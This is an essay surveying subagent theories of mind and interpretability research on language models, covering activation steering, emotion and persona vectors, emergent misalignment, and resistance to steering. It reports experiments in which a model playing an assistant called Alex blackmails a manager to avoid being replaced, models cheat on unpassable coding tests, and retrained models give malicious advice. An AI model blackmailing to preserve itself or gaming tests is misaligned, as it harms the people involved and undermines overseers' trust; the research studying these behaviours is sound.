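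A system's reflexes could keep control even after its planner has become more accurate. Suppose the system follows whichever of the two has the better overall record. The reflexes are right 90% of the time. The planner gets 60 of its first 100 decisions right and 97% right from then on. It will need about 430 more decisions before its record passes 90%, and until then the system will follow the less accurate reflexes. If the kind of situation is rare, those 430 decisions might never occur.

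Alexander compares this to a person who makes long-term plans and then eats a bag of crisps. He thinks completely single-minded AI systems are possible and will probably arrive eventually, but systems with weakness of will may come first. His suggestion resembles the theory that the brain follows whichever controller has the less uncertain estimates. In both, control depends more on past performance than on how strongly any part pushes.

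Whether such a weakness would make an AI safer depends on which part is dangerous. A trained reflex to refuse harmful requests might stop a planner that had formed a harmful plan. But the same weakness would cause harm if a reflex produced an action that the planner recognized as harmful but could not stop.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Auctions give control to the highest bidder. *Why Subagents?*, by John Wentworth, instead describes a mind as a committee that changes nothing unless every member agrees. His reason is mathematical. Suppose an agent has a finite number of options and doesn't rank some pairs of them, but its preferences are never circular, so it never pays to return to where it started. A committee of subagents, each with its own complete ranking, can always reproduce those preferences.

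Any member of the committee can block a change but none can force one, so the outcome depends heavily on where the committee starts. The same was true of the pizza that two subagents would not swap.

Such a committee can easily become paralysed. If each of ten members likes a random half of all proposed changes, they will all agree on only about one in a thousand. A comment on the essay suggests a more realistic version in which only some subagents are strong enough to block a particular decision. The mathematics doesn't explain where that strength comes from.

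Wentworth also uses the committee to explain why choices depend on history. A financial market can avoid obvious waste without having one stable set of preferences, because past trades determine which traders have money now. In a mind, past choices might similarly determine which subagents have influence. This could explain how a person's long-standing rule against drinking loses its force after a single lapse.

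In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew part of this argument. Nate Soares had persuaded him that subagents with vetoes can usually do better by making a contract. In the essay's example, John and David share a pizza, and they keep the one they have unless both prefer the one on offer.

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
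| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So they agree in advance that John will sometimes accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and that David will sometimes accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, and the only effect is that they get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. If ten percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni, each of them gains 0.1 on average.

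Subagents that keep making such contracts will come to act like one agent with a single preference ranking. This is a more exact version of the reply about merging, and neither side has to defeat the other. Such merging also threatens the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for keeping AI systems willing to be switched off, which relies on gaps in an AI's preferences that contracts would tend to fill.

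The essay lists several of the argument's weak points. John and David must look ahead when they sign the contract, even though they ignore the future when they accept or refuse a pizza. They may disagree about which offers are likely or how to divide the gains. Something also has to hold them to the contract once it works against them. Drives such as hunger and thirst can't sign a contract, so they could merge in this way only if evolution, training or a designer produced the same arrangement.

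### Two ways to pool subagents

A committee's decision is all or nothing, but a language model produces probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore treat each subagent as a set of probabilities over outcomes. They assume that a subagent favours the outcomes it considers likely. Each subagent also has a weight, and the weights sum to one. For two subagents with weights w₁ and w₂, linear pooling gives an outcome the probability

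P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂,

while logarithmic pooling gives it

P = P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one.

Linear pooling works like a lottery that picks one subagent, with a chance equal to its weight, to decide alone. Logarithmic pooling adds up the logarithms of the subagents' probabilities, much as Dulberg and colleagues' grid agents added up their action values. It is closer to how language models work. A model's last layer gives every possible word a score and converts the scores into probabilities, so if several parts of the network contribute to the scores, the result is a logarithmic pool.

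The two rules differ greatly in how much influence they give a minor subagent. Suppose a major subagent has a weight of 0.9 and a minor one has a weight of 0.1. The major subagent gives each of two options, A and B, a probability of 0.5.

| Minor subagent's probability for A | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One in a thousand | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| One in a million | 0.45 | 0.20 |
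| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.45 | 0.01 |

Under linear pooling, the minor subagent's small weight limits its influence, so it can never push the probability of A below 0.45 or above 0.55, however extreme its opinion. Logarithmic pooling has no such limit. The subagent can veto an option by giving it a probability close enough to zero, and it can even choose an option by making every alternative almost impossible.

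The minor subagent still doesn't dominate, because the major subagent could return the pool to even odds by raising its own probability for A from 0.5 to 0.994, even if the minor subagent assigned A a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A small weight protects against a subagent only when the others care about the outcome, because they can then easily outvote it.

### When every subagent gains

Lee and colleagues also examine whether all subagents can benefit from pooling. They score each outcome for a subagent by the logarithm of the probability that the subagent gave it. A subagent benefits if its average score is higher when the pool chooses than when the subagent chooses alone.

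With only two outcomes, two subagents that disagree can't both benefit from logarithmic pooling. If one gives A a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, pooling with equal weights produces about 0.79. The second subagent gains because the pool makes A more likely than that subagent would alone, while the first loses because the pool makes A less likely. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can sometimes make every subagent better off, but linear pooling can't do so with any number of outcomes.

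Suppose hunger and thirst have equal weights and choose among soup, bread and water. Both favour soup, but they disagree about the rest.

| | Hunger | Thirst | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Bread | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Water | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

When each subagent chooses alone, its average score is −0.67. In the logarithmic pool, both score −0.60, because each nearly vetoes the other's second choice, which leaves soup. In the linear pool, both score −2.33, because a fifth of the time each gets something it considers almost impossible.

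This measure of benefit is peculiar because it rewards a subagent for getting its most likely outcome more often and gives no credit for variety. Hunger would have chosen bread on two days out of five, yet it counts as better off when it gets soup nearly every day. Lee and colleagues chose the measure because developers train language models to give high probabilities to their training text, but a score that suits training may be a poor guide to what a subagent would want, if it wants anything.

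Lee and colleagues prove that, for some groups of subagents, even logarithmic pooling leaves at least one member worse off, whatever positive weights the members have. They also show that a subagent can benefit from joining a group while smaller subagents inside that subagent lose.

### Luigi and Waluigi

The same framework leads to a result about training an AI to behave well. Some users report that a language model can become easier to push into unhelpful behaviour after developers train it to be helpful. They call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues call the benevolent subagent Luigi and ask what happens to the other subagents when Luigi's weight rises but the model's overall behaviour hardly changes.

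Each subagent has a profile, which records how much it favours or disfavours each outcome compared with its own average. Waluigi's profile points against Luigi's. Leaving out a small error term, Lee and colleagues' bound is

rise in Waluigi's weight ≥ (δh² − εh) / c,

where δ is the rise in Luigi's weight, h is the strength of Luigi's profile, ε is the largest overall change in behaviour allowed, and c measures how strongly the two profiles oppose each other. Let h and c both be 1. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and ε is 0.02, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.08. Otherwise Luigi's extra influence would change the model's behaviour too much.

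Lee and colleagues state this bound for a case in which Waluigi is the only opposed subagent and none of the others loses weight. Those conditions can't hold together, because the weights must sum to one. If Luigi gains 0.10 and no other subagent loses anything, Waluigi must lose at least 0.10. The bound makes sense if the weight comes from neutral subagents, which neither support nor oppose Luigi and would lose 0.18 in the example. The general version of the theorem avoids the problem by subtracting whatever Luigi's allies lose.

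Because of that subtraction, Waluigi's weight doesn't have to increase. If a second subagent with the same profile as Luigi lost 0.10, the model would behave as before and Waluigi's weight could stay the same. It could also stay the same if ε were 0.10 or more, because the model's behaviour could then change as much as Luigi's extra weight required. Developers often limit how much training changes a model, to protect its other abilities, but they train it because they want its behaviour to change. The theorem therefore explains how a Waluigi effect could arise, but not how often the conditions for it occur.

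Lee and colleagues also prove that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small overall change. This result, too, is a first-order approximation and may fail when the change is large. They caution that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for components of a probability model, which need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a real network.

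### Are there any subagents to take control?

Some researchers who have modelled the brain's computations think it is wrong to describe a mind as a collection of subagents. They think goals compete, but only the whole system can plan, and it can follow only one complicated line of thought at a time. Hunger may influence what a dieter thinks about, but if she works out a route past the bakery, she does the planning herself, at a moment when hunger sets the goal. These researchers also expect AI systems built around language models to have separate components but not separate agents. Others reply that people deceive themselves too cleverly for this account to be right, and that drives seem to influence a decision at the same time more than they take turns.

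If the critics are right, Sotala's two dangers are not equally serious. Subsystems would be unable to scheme, so none could plot to seize the mechanism that allots priority, but the mechanism could still get stuck. A goal that was in charge for an hour might also have lasting effects if the whole system spent that hour planning how to achieve it. A person makes such a plan when she books a clinic during a calm week, and an AI could do the same by writing instructions for itself.

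The mathematics can't settle whether subagents exist. Wentworth's theorem shows that a committee could produce certain preferences, but an agent without a committee might have the same ones. Lee and colleagues prove that any set of probabilities can come from any number of different subagents. For example, a model that gives two options even odds could contain two equally weighted subagents that give the first option 80% and 20%, or two that give it 90% and 10%, or none. The model's output would be the same, so researchers would have to change something inside it, as steering experiments do, to find out whether it has parts that favor different options.

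## Experiments on competing tendencies inside language models

Researchers usually change a tendency inside a language model by activation steering. The model's activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, and they change that list in four steps:

1. They record the model's activity on texts that show some trait, such as rudeness, and on texts that don't.
2. They average each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity.
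3. They multiply this direction by a number, the steering strength, and add the result to the model's activity while it writes.
4. They compare the steered answers with unsteered ones.

In symbols, the new activity is

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original activity, v is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α weakens the trait.

When the trait is one of character or personality, v is called a persona vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can now produce one automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. It also describes ten persona vectors, two for each of the five main dimensions of personality, that researchers can add together to combine traits. These tendencies can therefore add up without one shutting out the rest, as hunger and thirst do when an animal sums its scores.

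Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features. Researchers work out what each feature represents from the texts that activate it.

### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adding directions that represent emotions to its internal activity. To find each direction, they had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged its activity for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They measured steering strength relative to the typical size of the model's activity, so at a strength of 0.05 the added vector is about a twentieth as large as the activity.

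In one test, the model played Alex, an AI assistant at a company. Alex learned from emails that a new system would soon replace it, and that the manager in charge of the change was having an affair. The table shows how often Alex blackmailed the manager.

| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
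| Away from "calm" | 66% |

A fairly small push therefore changed what the model did in about half of the runs. The fall to zero may be more informative than the rise to 72%, because steering stopped blackmail that had occurred without it. But subtracting a direction can also push activity below its normal range. The experiment used an early version of the model because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

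Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases. It cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" at a strength of −0.1, and about 70% of the time when steered toward it at +0.1. On one task it cheated 30% of the time without steering and every time at +0.05. Their example of a steered answer to this task contains no obvious sign of desperation. Hunger, by contrast, controlled the Minnesota volunteers' attention more than their actions.

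Strengthening a tendency didn't always give it more control. Blackmail was most common when "angry" was set to a strength of about 0.025, and became less common above that. At 0.1, Alex told the whole company about the affair in a furious email, so it had nothing left to threaten the manager with. The email was still readable, but the anger had disrupted the planning that blackmail requires.

Steering also had a limited effect on stated preferences. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, then gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Steering toward "blissful" at a strength of 0.5 raised an activity's score by 212 points on average. By the usual Elo formula, that would raise the model's chance of choosing one of two evenly matched activities from 50% to 77%. But "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 1,882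 points more than helping to defraud elderly people, so a 212-point shift would leave that preference almost unchanged.

### Personas that training strengthens

Training can strengthen a tendency more durably. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank. The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers.

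To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers compared 2.1 million features before and after retraining. They steered the original model with the 1,000 features that had increased most and found the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed them.

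A strong enough push makes a model write nonsense, so Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 for each feature and used the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Their results therefore show roughly the largest effect each feature can have while the model still makes sense. A stronger push may change the output more, but the output no longer amounts to a choice.

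In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured how much single features could change the behavior of four open-weight models. Steering with one feature made at most 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. It could also bring a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal.

No single feature seems to control every kind of bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate about facts, whereas a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy.

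A tendency can grow before it affects any answer. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona was already more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers on the main test. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reverse the effect, reducing misaligned answers to 0.1%. The toxic persona resembles Waluigi in Lee and colleagues' theorem, except that training on good answers strengthens Waluigi, while training on bad answers strengthened the toxic persona.

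### Models that correct a steered answer

Some models recover while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain subjects while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one run, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a fairly good explanation of probability, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

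The researchers chose steering strengths at which a model's first attempt scored an average of about 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each improved in less than 1%. In 7,892 trials without steering, no model started again.

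Steering therefore prevailed in most answers, even in the most resistant model. The true rate of recovery may be higher, because the researchers counted only corrections that a model announced. Recovery was most common when steering was slightly weaker than the chosen level. Much weaker steering didn't take the answer far enough off topic to need correcting, and stronger steering led to repetition.

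Much of this resistance may come from the model reading its own text. When the researchers removed the steering but kept the off-topic opening, Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in similar steered runs. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The model can therefore correct an answer without detecting the steering, and steering makes correction harder.

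The text a model writes after a correction also helps it stay on topic. Under continued steering, text that followed a correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text that followed a supplied on-topic opening of the same length and 8.7 for text with no opening. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced successful recoveries only from 3.8% to 2.8%, so most of the resistance to steering must have other sources.

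The balance also depends on instructions. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised successful recoveries to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues point out that such resistance could protect a model from an attacker who steers it, but could also interfere with steering meant to make it safer.

### Could a tendency strengthen itself?

In these steering experiments, a person chose the direction and strength, much as experimenters switch on hunger neurons in a mouse that has just eaten. The results show what a tendency does once someone has amplified it, but not that it would become so strong without help or could amplify itself. Emergent misalignment is closer to ordinary conditions, because nobody adds the toxic persona by hand. But the persona grows stronger because training on the examples reinforces the behaviour it produces, rather than through anything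 it does to promote itself.

A direction in a model's activity is also not necessarily a subagent. The direction for "desperate" is a fixed list of numbers without beliefs or plans, so it couldn't try to stay in control as Sotala's subagents might. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same direction is active when the model processes text about a desperate fictional character. They found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, though the model can access earlier parts of a conversation.

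That ability could still produce a feedback loop. If desperation leads a model to write an urgent sentence, reading that sentence may increase activity in the "desperate" direction and make the next one more urgent. In one transcript of a programming task, this activity rose as attempts failed and dropped after the model passed the tests by cheating. This is weak evidence, from a single transcript, that the tendency doesn't grow without limit. Researchers could test for a loop by steering only the first paragraph of an answer and measuring whether the effect grew or faded afterwards.

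### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a single wrong goal dominated a model, its mistakes should be similar each time it tried the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally gave models each task at least 30 times to see how far this was true. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and divided each model's error into two parts:

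error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose two agents each write a program many times, and every program has to pass ten tests. The first agent's programs always fail the same five tests, and the second's fail a different random five each time. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, both agents have an average squared error of 0.5. The first agent's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0%. Half of the second agent's error is variance, so its incoherence is 50%.

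The same calculation works for Alex's blackmail, with "no blackmail" as the right answer. Steering toward desperation raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, which lowered incoherence from 78% to 28%, so the bad behaviour also became more consistent.

In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect. When a model answered the same question many times, its longer attempts were less consistent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy.

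The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

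This is evidence against a single wrong goal that controls every run, but not against temporary capture. If two tendencies each took complete control in half of the runs, the outcomes would vary widely even though a single tendency controlled each run. An observer who averaged the choices of the hungry and thirsty mice would likewise miss their long bouts of eating and drinking. The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers expect bias to matter more when training rewards the wrong goal. The models date from 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

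Averaging several answers makes a model more consistent, because it divides the variance by the number of answers. If error is half bias and half variance, averaging ten answers reduces incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 50% to about 9%. This works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a threatening email.

### Debate within a line of reasoning

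A model can also disagree with itself when it reasons at length. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used 8,262 problems to compare two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with related models that lacked this training, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B. Another language model judged whether each piece of reasoning contained features of a conversation. The table shows how much more common each feature was in the reasoning models, in percentage points, after adjusting for length.

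| Feature | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering its own questions | 35 | 46 |
| Shifting to another perspective | 21 | 38 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | 19 | 34 |

To test whether such debate improves reasoning, the researchers steered DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a feature that is active on expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and made the model question and check itself more. Steering the other way lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the feature may have contributed little to the model's success at its normal strength.

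Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) conclude more broadly, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, that debate between perspectives accounts for reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. The steering result is too weak to support that claim, because it comes from a small model playing an arithmetic game. Stronger support comes from training experiments in which Kim and colleagues rewarded models only for accuracy and correct formatting. The models still began to question themselves and change perspective more often.

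It is less clear that the perspectives are separate subsystems. The researchers tested their judge on transcripts of human debates, where it attributed words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. The judge can therefore distinguish speakers when there are several, but a novelist can write a convincing quarrel alone, and a model might do the same without separate subsystems. The perspectives also mostly differ on how to reach the same right answer, whereas hunger and thirst are satisfied by different things.

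### A shared workspace

If a model does contain separate processes, they may share some information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have something like the brain's global workspace. According to global workspace theory, most of what the brain does is automatic, but a small part of its information becomes widely available, so a person can report it and reason with it.

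The researchers looked for such information with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which measures how a model's internal activity affects what it later writes, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places these concepts in a band of Claude's intermediate layers. The model can report them, hold them in mind when asked, and use them in reasoning steps that it doesn't write down.

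A workspace could let one tendency affect more of what a model does. If the thought that Alex will soon be replaced enters the workspace, it could affect Alex's plans as well as its next sentence. But the thought would also be available to any process that opposes blackmail. The workspace finding is about which information is widely available, so it doesn't establish which tendency would determine Alex's choice.

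A process may be able to control what happens without using the workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists the control of breathing among the brain's invisible processes, and breathing control can override a diver's will. Steering Claude toward desperation likewise made it cheat without leaving an obvious trace in its text. Applying the Jacobian lens to those steered runs could show whether desperation had entered the workspace or influenced the code from outside it.
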